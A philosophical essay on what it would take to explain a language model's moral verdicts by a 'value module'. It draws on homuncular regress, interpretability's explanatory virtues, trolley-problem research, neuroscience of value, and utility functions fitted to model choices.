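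Peter Lipton, another philosopher of science, added that a contrastive explanation should cite a difference between the two sides. Breaking the promise does a harm of 4 in both stories, so citing this harm, although accurate, cannot explain why the model classed one breach as "wrong" and the other as "permissible". The benefit differs by 9, which according to B accounts for the whole difference in score. B also implies that the film case would have come out as "permissible" if the harm had been lowered to 2 or the benefit raised to 2. A states only that the module's output was "wrong" in one case and "permissible" in the other.

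### A module that judges is a smaller judge

Cummins thinks that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as the capacity to see depth or learn a language. *Functional analysis* explains a capacity by breaking it down into less problematic capacities, organised so that exercising them in the right order amounts to exercising the original one. In his example, an assembly line can produce a complicated product because each station can do a simple task, and doing these tasks in a certain order produces the product. According to the abstract of *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull* (2022), citing causal laws is a good way to explain changes of state but not capacities. So a cause might explain why the model gave one verdict without explaining its ability to give such verdicts.

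Mechanist philosophers ask for something similar but insist that the parts be real. One of them, Carl Craver, warns against "filler terms" such as "process" and "represent", which can make a gap in an explanation look like a step. "Judge" is a filler term if we are trying to explain judgement.

Cummins separates the analysis of a capacity from the analysis of the system into components, because the two do not always match. They match on an assembly line, where each task has its own station. But in a neural network, "estimate the harm" might be a real step in the computation even if it is spread over thousands of components that also do other things. An account could then pass the test of decomposition even if the system contains nothing that should be called a module.

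Decomposition matters because of an old problem in explaining the mind. Suppose we explain how a person reasons by saying that a control centre in the brain looks at incoming information and decides what to do. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, this explains the mind by postulating a smaller mind inside it, a *homunculus* or little man. To explain how the little man reasons, we would need another little man inside him, and so on without end.

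A value module that judges cases leads to the same regress. The model calls it wrong to skip the visit for a film because its module judges that this is wrong. We then have to explain how the module makes that judgement. If it uses a smaller module for judging broken promises, we have to explain how the smaller module judges them. Each step assumes a part that already makes moral judgements, so no step explains how anything makes them.

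The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known reply in *Brainstorms* (1978). In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he describes it as replacing the little man with a committee whose members are less clever than the person. Each member is made up of another committee with even less clever members, and so on until the members are so stupid that they can only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can replace these last members, so the regress is finite and does no harm.

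Dennett later changed his mind about part of this. In an interview with Big Think, he finds a mistake in the picture of agents made of smaller agents, like Russian dolls, and he came to emphasise competition between the brain's parts. That emphasis seems sensible for neural networks too, because nobody assigned their components roles, and some may raise the score of "wrong" while others lower it. But the regress can end whether the parts cooperate or compete.

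#### Does the reply cover moral judgement?

A part can be less capable than the whole just by being narrower. Suppose one part of a model judges broken promises, another judges cruelty and a third judges theft. Each is less capable than the whole model, but the first still judges that breaking a promise is wrong. We could split it into one part for promises to friends and another for promises to strangers, and keep dividing indefinitely, without explaining how any part makes a moral judgement. Dennett's reply therefore works only if the division eventually reaches parts that do something other than make moral judgements.

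B seems to achieve this. It has four steps: estimate the harm, estimate the benefit, subtract, and compare the result with 2. The last two are simple enough for the least intelligent of Dennett's homunculi. Estimating harm could also be mostly non-moral prediction, such as predicting how lonely the friend will feel and for how long.

Putting loneliness on the same scale as a child's life looks more like a moral judgement, but the model doesn't have to deliberate about it each time. Training could have fixed the numbers by which it multiplies loneliness and death, just as someone decides that 20 degrees is comfortable and sets a thermostat, which then only compares temperatures.

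Other cases are harder. Suppose the woman skips the visit because her friend has been spreading lies about her, and the model answers that he deserved it. "Decide whether he deserved it" sounds like a moral judgement, so we need to break it down, perhaps into whether he did something harmful, whether he meant to and whether her response was in proportion. We then need to break down "in proportion" too. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could specify what counts as deserved, or cruel, without using other moral words.

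If they are right, there are limits to what we can understand, but the regress doesn't restart. A neural network's operations are arithmetic, so we already know that the committee has a bottom level and that nobody there is judging anything. We may lack a description of the levels in between that a person could follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name *alien concepts* for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that humans cannot understand even with help. They conjecture, without yet having an argument for it, that interpretability research depends on models having few or no such concepts.

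Decomposition explains how a system comes to say "wrong", and that explanation can leave open whether the system is right. Non-moral steps could therefore add up to a moral judgement even if facts about what *is* the case do not settle what *ought* to be. Someone who thinks moral truths are quite unlike natural facts can still accept that a network produces its verdicts by arithmetic.

In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor rejects the demand for ever stupider parts, arguing that it is not a fallacy to give the parts of a mind the same capacities as the whole. Figdor has a point. If a jury convicts because all twelve jurors voted to convict, their votes are a good explanation of the verdict even though the jurors judge guilt too. We can interview them separately and work out what would have happened if one had voted differently. But this explains only the jury's verdict. To explain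 how anyone can judge guilt at all, we would have to ask how the jurors do it.

### Valid explanations and good ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a definition that covers some of the same ground as the five tests. They define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the network and the probabilities it gives to possible next words, rather than the software around it.
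- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but leaves out the steps.
- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that we can test.

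The first condition is too narrow here because it covers only the model. A value module could be a filter in the software around the model, and an explanation of the network alone would leave it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field settled on models rather than whole systems by historical accident.

An explanation that meets all four conditions is *valid*, but it might not be any good. *Evaluating Explanations* begins with two research teams who analysed the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid explanations that contradicted each other. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list *explanatory virtues*, features that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take them from four approaches in the philosophy of science:

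- From Bayesian accounts, which work with probabilities, they take accuracy, precision, prior plausibility, descriptiveness, co-explanation, power and unification.
- Thomas Kuhn's list shares accuracy and unification with these, and adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness.
- Deutsch's contribution is that an explanation should be hard to vary as well as falsifiable.
- The nomological approach values explanations that appeal to general laws.

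A precise explanation makes narrow, risky predictions. Descriptiveness is how well an explanation predicts each observation separately, and co-explanation is how much better it predicts them together. Power corresponds to descriptiveness and unification to co-explanation, but they apply to all the data we might expect to see rather than the data we have.

The formula for co-explanation is the logarithm of

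P(all the observations) ÷ the product of P(each observation),

with every probability conditional on the explanation. Suppose an account implies that a model is either strict or lenient, with equal probability. A strict model condemns both white lies and late library books, and a lenient one condemns neither. The probability of "wrong" is then 0.5 for each case, and also 0.5 for both together. Multiplying the separate probabilities would give only 0.25. The ratio is 2, so the account connects the two verdicts. For an account that treated them as unrelated coin tosses, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

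Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. They illustrate this with the *straightforward explanation* of an output, their term for a complete trace of the computation. For the film case, it would list every number the network computed between reading the story and answering "wrong". A model with 7 billion weights performs very roughly 14 billion additions and multiplications for each token, so the trace for a 50-token story would have about 700 billion lines.

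The trace is valid because it is about the model, refers only to real numbers inside it and has no gaps, and anyone could check it. It is also a formal proof that this input produces this output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give it full marks for accuracy and precision. But it is extremely complex, predicts nothing new, treats every input separately and appeals to no general principles. It is also easy to vary, since slightly changing a single weight would usually not affect the model's performance.

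The five tests give a similar result. We can write down the weights without looking at any verdicts, change one and rerun the network to see what happens, and be sure that no line of the trace is a moral judgement. But the trace of the film case does not let us predict the verdict in the next case. Running the network on the new case would give us the verdict without our having predicted it. The trace also does poorly on contrast, because almost every number would differ between the film and rescue cases, and the trace does not show which differences mattered.

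Hypothesis A is therefore too simple, because it leaves out everything between the question and the answer, while the full trace fails by leaving out nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends a method called *Compact Proofs* for measuring explanations that lie between these two. Researchers use an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy on some task is at least a certain figure. They could prove this without an explanation by running every input, but that takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof with nearly as high a figure. Nobody yet knows how to get useful results from this method for much larger models.

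### Which tests are necessary

Independent identification is necessary, because an account that fails this test completely is circular. Difference-making is also necessary, at least if "the module produced the verdict" is a causal claim. Accounts can pass either test to different degrees. For example, an intervention might change the verdict in 95 per cent of the cases where it should, or in 60 per cent.

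New predictions are harder to classify. Cummins argues that we can predict a system without understanding it, as we do with tide tables, and understand it without being able to predict it. We know why a falling leaf swirls, but nobody could calculate its path. An engineer who knows all of a computing machine's rules can explain everything it is able to do, but may not be able to predict its next move without knowing its starting state. So it would be too strict to demand that an account of a value module predict every verdict, especially since chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. But our account of the leaf still implies that it would fall straight down in a vacuum, and we could discover that it doesn't. An account of a value module must also be open to being wrong about something we have not yet observed. How much it predicts beyond that is a matter of degree.

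Decomposition is a matter of degree. A blown fuse can correctly explain why a house is dark even if we don't know why fuses blow, and the jury example shows that a part can explain a verdict even if it makes judgements of its own. But the less we decompose the module, the less we have explained about moral judgement. Without any decomposition, we can at best learn where in the system the judging happens.

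An explanation of a single verdict should usually show why the system did not give the opposite one. This requirement is weaker for an explanation of how the system generalises across thousands of cases, which can be useful even if it can't account for the verdicts in close cases.

A defender of the bare statement "it has a value module" might reply that these demands are unfair because every explanation stops somewhere. If we keep asking why morphine makes people sleep, we eventually reach laws of physics that nobody has explained. The defender might argue that if physicists may stop there, we may stop at the value module.

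Cummins's account of laws suggests part of what a non-circular explanation must supply. In fundamental physics, he says, all we can do is say how things are. The laws of motion apply to everything, so the things that obey them have no special constitution that explains why they do. The laws of psychology and geology hold only for certain kinds of system, and they hold because of how those systems are put together. A model's habit of condemning trivial excuses for breaking promises also depends on how the model is put together, so we can try to explain the habit instead of only describing it.

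Stopping at a rough account can be reasonable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that such an account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires much more. But wherever we stop, the explanation should take us beyond the question we started with. If we learn that the module subtracts benefit from harm, we can go on to ask why its threshold is 2, whereas learning that it outputs "wrong" whenever the system says "wrong" still leaves us asking why the system says so.

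## The same dispute about a moral faculty in human beings

The search for a faculty behind moral judgement began with human beings. In 1725 the philosopher Francis Hutcheson wrote that God has given us "a Moral Sense, to direct our Actions". Prinz's *Is Morality Innate?* opens its case against such faculties with this remark. Taken alone, the remark explains no more than the doctor's answer about opium, because someone who asks why people condemn cruelty learns only that people have a sense for condemning things like cruelty.

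Hutcheson and the other British moralists offered more than this, because they tied moral judgement to feelings. As Prinz summarises their view, an act is wrong if, with full knowledge and no bias, we would disapprove of those who do it. Disapproval is still very close to what we want to explain, but Prinz treats it as a family of emotions such as anger, disgust and guilt, and an experimenter can produce some of these without mentioning morality.

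The psychologists Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at a harmless word such as "often", then asked them to judge characters in stories. People judged the characters more harshly when a story contained the word, and even condemned characters whom a control group described in positive terms. This is evidence that disgust makes a difference to moral judgement, and nobody could have looked for it without first saying what the moral sense consists of. The experiment doesn't explain why people normally condemn one act and allow another that looks much like it.

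### A grammar of action

The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser are the best-known defenders of the strongest modern case for a moral faculty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* calls their programme perhaps the most influential to combine innate and cultural factors. They start from an analogy with language. English speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical even if they can't state the rule it breaks, and the linguist Noam Chomsky explained this by unconscious rules that people apply to the sentence's structure. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, propose that all humans have a moral faculty that works in a similar way on the causes and consequences of actions.

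Two stories from the research show how this *universal moral grammar* is supposed to work. In both, a runaway train is about to kill five men, and a bystander can throw a switch that turns it onto a side track for a while. In Ned's story, the only heavy object on the side track is a man, whose body would slow the train and give the five time to escape. In Oscar's story, there is a heavy object on the side track that would slow the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of it. The proposed steps are roughly these:

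1. Break the scene into acts and events: Ned throws the switch, the train turns, it hits the man, it slows down, the five escape.
2. Work out which events cause which, and who comes to harm.
3. Work out the agent's plan, separating the goal from the means to it and from mere side effects.
4. Apply stored rules to the result.

The relevant rule, the *principle of double effect*, holds that harming someone for the greater good may be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is a necessary means to that good.

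The third step takes some knowledge of trains and intentions, but no moral judgement. We can carry it out by imagining the side track without the man. Ned's train would then have nothing to slow it and would kill the five, so hitting the man is part of how Ned's plan works. Oscar's train would hit the heavy object anyway. The fourth step does use a rule with moral content, but applying it could be as simple as checking a description against a list.

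### The trolley data

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, showed stories like these to visitors to the Moral Sense Test website between September 2003 and January 2004. About 5,000 people from 120 countries responded to the four scenarios in the analysis. Each visitor read three dilemmas and a control story in which someone could save lives without causing any harm. The researchers excluded the 2.7 per cent who failed a control and compared only each person's first answer, so that one story could not influence the judgement of another.

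| Character | What the character does | The one death is | Share calling it permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turns the train onto a side track where one person is standing | a side effect | 89% |
| Frank | Shoves a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train | a means | 11% |
| Ned | Throws a switch so that a man's body slows the train | a means | 56% |
| Oscar | Throws a switch so that an object behind a man slows the train | a side effect | 72% |

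The Denise and Frank stories differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. Frank touches his victim and creates a new threat, while Denise redirects an existing one. Hauser and colleagues wrote the Ned and Oscar stories to remove these differences, and a gap of 16 points remained. The printed texts still differ in small details (the driver faints only in Oscar's story), but it is hard to see why these would matter.

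The researchers grouped participants by age, sex, religion, education or exposure to moral philosophy, and the same gap appeared in all 16 groups large enough to test. This is weaker evidence about humanity in general, because everyone had to read English and 2,218 of the 2,646 people who judged Denise or Frank were from the United States.

The principle of double effect also leaves much of the pattern unexplained. Denise and Oscar both kill one person as a side effect of turning a train, but their figures differ by 17 points, slightly more than the difference the principle was meant to explain. Ned and Frank both use a man as a means, yet their figures differ by 45 points. A majority also allowed Ned to do what the principle, read strictly, forbids. The principle therefore looks more like one influence among several than a rule that settles the verdict.

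Hauser and colleagues also asked people to justify their answers. They set a very low standard, counting a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two stories and claimed that the judgement rested on it. Of 597 people who allowed Denise's act but not Frank's, the researchers set aside 267 who gave no answer or added assumptions of their own, such as that a man's body can't stop a train. Seventy per cent of the rest failed to give a sufficient justification. They typically said that their judgement was a gut feeling, or that killing is wrong, which doesn't explain why killing was acceptable for Denise.

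The numbers are much smaller for Ned and Oscar. Few people who read both stories in one session judged the two acts differently, so the researchers wrote again to people who had seen only one. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Oscar's act permissible but not Ned's. Only 23 of their justifications were clear enough to use, and 20 of those were insufficient.

This makes it unlikely that most people consciously apply the principle. It doesn't show that they apply it unconsciously, because people would also be unable to explain a judgement that came from an emotion or a habit. The evidence for the principle is that people judge Ned and Oscar differently. As Hauser and colleagues point out, an aversion to up-close, personal violence can't explain that difference, since both men only throw a switch.

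### What the grammar adds to a moral sense

A bare moral sense fails all five tests, but the grammar clearly passes three. It decomposes the judgement, replacing "judges the act" with steps such as working out what causes what. It makes new predictions, because anyone can write another pair of stories that differ only in whether the harm is a means, and it would count against the principle if people judged them alike. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) took this further by testing principles about action, intention and physical contact on 30 scenarios, plus two controls. The grammar also handles contrast, citing a difference between Oscar and Ned to explain why people are more willing to excuse Oscar.

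The evidence for independent identification is mixed. We can tell whether a harm is a means to an end without consulting anyone's verdict, but nobody has identified the part of the mind that does this when people read the story. The evidence for difference-making is weaker. Hauser and colleagues changed the stories without altering the supposed faculty, and any mind that can tell a means from a side effect might respond to that change.

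The rules therefore turned the name into an explanation. If we deleted the word "faculty" from the theory and kept the four steps, we could still make the same predictions about Ned and Oscar.

Ordinary mental processes could also carry out these steps. Cushman (2013) offers a rival account of the trolley cases, in which people evaluate actions and outcomes separately. Most of us have learned to dislike shoving people, whatever the result, but have no such dislike of throwing a switch. This explains the judgements about Denise and Frank without a special set of moral rules. To explain those about Ned and Oscar, the account needs a further assumption, perhaps that people treat "hit the man" as a separate action when it is part of Ned's plan.

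Brain scans give little support to a separate moral organ. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* (Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, 2018) reviews studies that compared people's brains while they assessed moral material and similar non-moral material. Moral judgement drew on networks spread around the brain that overlapped extensively with those for emotion, memory, imagination, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. We would expect this overlap if people judge Ned with the same abilities they use to work out why a neighbour moved his car. It counts against a physically separate module more than against the grammar's four steps, which could run on shared brain networks.

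### Five foundations and the demand for details

Moral foundations theory, which Haidt developed with Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and others, divides morality by subject. According to the theory, evolution has prepared people to react to five kinds of concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) call this preparation a "first draft" of the moral mind, which culture then revises. Each foundation has an *original trigger*, linked to a problem our ancestors regularly faced, and *current triggers* that people have since come to associate with it. For example, the smell of rotten meat might be an original trigger for sanctity, and an insult to a holy book a current one.

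Sorting moral concerns into foundations is useful, and it helps researchers remember that people moralise about more than harm. The danger is in citing a foundation as a cause. If the only evidence for a loyalty foundation is that people condemn things like burning flags, then saying "He condemned burning the flag because of his loyalty foundation" is close to appealing to Hutcheson's moral sense, with five senses instead of one.

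In 2011 the philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland objected that moral foundations theory relied on innate modules without properly specifying them. They also found the list of foundations contrived. According to *Under- and Overspecification in Moral Foundation Theory* (Braicovich 2022), they thought the theory lacked an account of how the brain implements the foundations, how the foundations develop in children, and which genes are responsible.

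Haidt and Joseph replied that this demanded too much. They are surely right about genes, and Braicovich agrees, because no theory of innate mental content could currently meet that demand. We can also explain how a heart pumps blood without listing the genes that build it. Haidt and Joseph answered the objection that scans show no moral modules by saying that a psychological module need not be a module in the brain. This is fair, since one function can be spread over many regions, but anyone who claims that there is a loyalty module still needs evidence for it. Braicovich thinks the theory must at least prove consistent with the neuroscience.

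Haidt and his colleagues also conceded that readers could accept the theory without accepting modularity, provided they agreed that experience is not the only thing that organises the moral mind. This made the theory much easier to defend but less of an explanation, since few psychologists would deny that people learn some moral reactions more readily than others.

Braicovich's own objection concerns the triggers, and it seems more damaging than the missing genes. The original trigger for sanctity is fairly simple, since a foul smell causes disgust. Haidt describes the original trigger for loyalty as anything that reveals who is a team player and who is a traitor. But recognising someone as a traitor already involves most of the moral judgement, so the loyalty foundation contains a smaller judge of the kind that decomposition is supposed to remove. The theory's defenders also allow that culture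 can connect almost anything to a foundation. Unless they can say in advance which connections will form, no pattern of condemnation would count against the theory.

In 2009 they invited other researchers to challenge the list, which led them to add a sixth foundation, liberty. Braicovich admires this openness, and it is better than defending a fixed list, but Malebranche complained about this same practice of adding a faculty whenever a new kind of judgement turns up. Six foundations explain more than five only if we can identify the sixth one's trigger separately and derive predictions from it that we can't get from the other five.

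At least one of the theory's predictions has met some resistance. Kevin Smith and colleagues tested the theory on Australian twins and found the foundations neither heritable nor stable. In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt answered "Probably". The twin result matters less for the "first draft" than it may seem, because heritability measures how far genes account for *differences* between people. Having two eyes, for example, is innate but barely heritable, because nearly everyone is born with two. Still, the twin study could have either supported or contradicted the theory, and the theory needs more tests like that.

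### Morality without a faculty

Prinz thinks that none of the abilities behind morality should be called a moral faculty. He counts a trait as innate if people acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to it. To argue from universal moral rules to innate ones, he says, we would have to show that the rules really are universal, that innateness is the only plausible explanation, and that the innate machinery is specific to morality. Fire and clothing are found nearly everywhere, but nobody thinks they are innate. People everywhere can hear the differences between speech sounds, but so can chinchillas, which suggests the ability did not evolve for language.

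Prinz's main example is the rule against harming people, perhaps the likeliest candidate for a universal. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had beheaded an innocent person from the next village. We could protect the rule by allowing harm when there is an overriding reason. But if any culture can supply its own overriding reasons, the rule becomes "avoid harm except when it's okay not to", and Prinz points out that it would still be true if we replaced "harm" with any other verb. Nobody could break such a rule, so it does not explain why anyone follows it.

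This objection is strong against a vague rule about harm but much weaker against the principle of double effect, which does rule something out. Prinz's other two demands are a bigger problem for the claim that the grammar is innate. Even if people everywhere distinguished Ned's case from Oscar's, they might do so because everyone has to learn what other people intend.

Prinz suggests that instead of having a moral faculty, people are naturally sociable, dislike seeing their friends suffer, and recognise that a society without some rules against violence would collapse. He compares morality with a flea circus, in which fleas appear to play catch but are only pushing away a ball that the trainer has coated with a chemical they dislike. Prinz admits that much of his story about harm is armchair speculation, so it does more to show that an alternative to innate rules is possible than to show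 that it is true. But we can observe sociability without looking at moral judgements, which gives his account an advantage over one based on a moral sense.

His examples of cultural variety are also compatible with an innate ability to *learn* moral rules. Starlings learn their songs from other birds, but with equipment that evolved for learning songs. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, defend a theory of this kind that Stich developed with Chandra Sripada. One mechanism identifies which behaviour the community punishes, infers the rule and passes it to a second mechanism. The second stores the rules, detects violations, and motivates people to obey the rules and to punish those who don't. This is a real decomposition, because a child could notice that people get angry at those who eat pork and still not judge that eating pork is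 wrong.

Kelly and Stich compare Sripada and Stich's theory with a model drawn from the psychologist Elliot Turiel's work, in which the mind has separate domains for moral rules and conventions. Researchers in Turiel's tradition ask children whether it would be all right to break a rule if the teacher said there was no such rule. The two-domain model predicts that a child who thinks an act is wrong whatever the teacher says will also think it wrong in other countries, and will mention a victim when explaining why. Kelly and Stich argue that a growing body of evidence contradicts this prediction and is consistent with Sripada and Stich's theory. That evidence is a good reason to reject the two-domain model, but it gives only modest support to Sripada and Stich's theory, because that theory allows the mind to store almost any rule that a community punishes people for breaking.

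### Does the brain compute value?

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about choices much simpler than moral ones, such as a monkey's choice between two amounts of juice. Many believe that the brain gives each option a value on a common scale and picks the highest. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the evidence doesn't show this for the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, or for any other part of the brain.

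Economists infer values from choices. If a monkey picks apples over oranges, they infer that it values apples more. If it picks oranges after eating an apple, they can suppose that the value of apples has fallen. Hayden and Niv warn that if we can always adjust the value to fit recent events, then value "adds no additional explanatory power" beyond the events and choices themselves. Some choices also fit no single scale of value, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

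Recording from neurons does not automatically remove the circularity. Suppose we find cells whose firing perfectly matches an option's value. We measured that value by the animal's preferences, so the cells might be signalling preference, or something else that goes with it, such as attention. To tell these apart, we would need a case in which value and preference differ, but we have no measure of value apart from preference.

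Hayden and Niv also describe how an animal could choose well without valuing each option. Some learning systems directly strengthen the tendency to repeat any action that turns out better than expected. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such a system might end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes an action that yields the most juice, but nobody could tell from those numbers that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

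Some evidence suggests that people learn like this. In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. This makes sense if they had learned to pick one option and avoid the other in each pair, but makes little sense if they had stored the value of each option.

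Researchers who record value signals reply that some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex track how much an animal wants a particular good, wherever the good appears and whatever movement the animal must make to get it, which is hard to explain if the cells only encode actions. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, a leading defender of this view, also has evidence that the signals affect choices. In a 2020 *Nature* paper, which he discussed on the BJKS Podcast, he and his colleagues reported that stimulating this region in monkeys with a weak electric current shifted their choices in a predictable direction, while a strong current made their choices more erratic.

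This is stronger evidence than any correlation, because the experimenters changed the supposed component without changing the juice. It is therefore hard to argue that the activity is only a by-product of choosing. But a current that strengthened a *preference* for one juice over another could also shift choices predictably, so the experiment does not show that the cells use a common scale. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, add that animals don't need this region for simple choices between things whose value they have directly experienced. They favour the view that the region represents the structure of a task or environment, which an animal can use to predict outcomes and their value.

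Hayden and Niv suggest a way to test whether the cells use a common scale. If they do, values should add up. A monkey would first learn that two pictures each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice and that a third promises 0.2. It would then see the first two together for the first time. Cells that encode value should respond to the pair much as they respond to the third picture, although the pictures look different and the monkey has not yet chosen anything. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had done this experiment. A positive result would give "value" a meaning beyond "whatever the monkey picks". It would be even more convincing if the response stayed the same when the experimenters made the monkey like one of the pictures more without giving it more juice.

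## Evidence from behaviour: values fitted to a model's choices

Hayden and Niv's warning about explaining choices by values inferred from those same choices applies to language models too. But a language model will answer thousands of questions, so researchers can at least check whether one set of values fits all its answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt, concluded that large models have coherent value systems that their developers did not explicitly program.

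### From choices to numbers

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which implied state each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options. Suppose a model chooses falling poverty over the kayak 9 times out of 10 when poverty is option A, and 7 times out of 10 when it is option B. The recorded preference for falling poverty is the average, 80 per cent.

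Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. A program therefore selected which pairs to try next, favouring outcomes that looked close in value and had come up in few questions so far.

The next step was to turn the choices into a *utility function*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Mazeika and colleagues used a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as slightly different each time the outcome comes up, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². The model picks x over y whenever x gets the higher draw, so

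P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If the two means are 1 apart and the variances sum to 1, the fraction is 1 and the probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84. If the variances sum to 4, the probability drops to Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, because the draws are noisier. If the means are equal, the probability is 0.5. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices.

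A model that prefers a fall in poverty to a kayak has not judged any act right or wrong, so we would need a further reason to think that the utilities fitted to such preferences also underlie its moral judgements.

### How coherent the choices were

No utility function can fit choices that form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x). Mazeika and colleagues estimated how often a model's choices among three random outcomes do this. A model that chose between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. The estimate for the largest models was below 1 per cent. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately.

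The next test used lotteries. For an agent that follows *expected utility theory*, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 3 and $0 has a utility of 1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 2. The researchers had the models compare lotteries with ordinary outcomes. The gap between a lottery's fitted utility and this average shrank as models got larger. The gap also shrank with model size when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" and the individual candidates who might win.

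This is a better test than the one based on cycles. It resembles Hayden and Niv's proposal to check whether a monkey's response to two pictures together is the sum of its responses to each, because both tests require the value of the whole to follow from values measured separately for the parts.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. The larger the model, the more closely the utility of an intermediate state, such as working hard, matched the chance that it would lead to a good final state, such as a promotion. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, under which hard work made a promotion less likely.

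Finally, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is impressive if there were many paintings to choose from, but the utilities still mispredicted the answer in up to two cases out of five. Since no painting was in danger, the test compares two ways of asking a model what it prefers.

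The finding that attracted most attention was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody offered GPT-4o this trade. The researchers fitted utilities for saving various numbers of people from each country, then drew a curve through them for each country:

utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b.

Suppose a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Saving one Japanese person then has the same utility as saving ten Americans, because ln(10) is about 2.3. This ten-to-one ratio summarises many answers of "A" or "B" through two rounds of curve-fitting. It might describe those answers very well and still predict poorly what GPT-4o would do if it were helping to run a hospital.

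### A reward that only restates the behaviour

Some ways of assigning values to a model could never fail to fit. Suppose a model that reads the film case answers "wrong" with probability 0.8 and "permissible" with probability 0.2. Someone suggests that it does so because it is pursuing a *reward*, a number that measures how good each answer is by the model's own lights. We can always find a reward that makes this true by taking the natural logarithm of each probability:

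reward for "wrong" = ln(0.8) = −0.22

reward for "permissible" = ln(0.2) = −1.61

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning often want high rewards but also varied answers, so they maximise the expected reward plus the *entropy* of the answers. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, and about 0.69 if it gives two answers equally often. Here is how three policies (ways of behaving) do by this standard:

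| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "wrong" | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Answer "wrong" half the time | −0.92 | 0.69 | −0.22 |
| Answer "wrong" 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

No policy scores above 0, so the best one is the model's existing policy. This is because the best policy always gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Here the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability for that answer, so raising e to that power returns the original probability.

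We could fit a reward just as well if the model answered "wrong" 30 per cent of the time. We could also fit one to a weighted coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and describe the coin as pursuing a reward of −0.22 for heads. The claim that the model says "wrong" because it assigns a reward of −0.22 to saying "wrong" is therefore a numerical version of Hypothesis A, the empty account of the module.

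Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, prove a general version of this for whole texts. They treat the text so far as the *state* and the next token as the *action*. A *Q-function* gives, for each action in each state, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. It is a *soft* Q-function if entropy counts as well as reward. The best policy is then

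P(token) = e^(Q(token)/β) ÷ the sum of e^(Q/β) over all tokens,

where β sets how much entropy counts. This is the softmax function again, applied to Q instead of a language model's scores for the next token, which researchers call *logits*. We can simply rename the logits "Q", and then work backwards from them to a reward.

Every language model is therefore optimal for some reward. As far as I can see, this includes a network with random weights that produces gibberish, because the argument depends only on the logits. Rafailov and colleagues use the result to analyse direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They do not present it as a discovery about what models value, and they warn that the reward implied by an arbitrary model may not be well-behaved.

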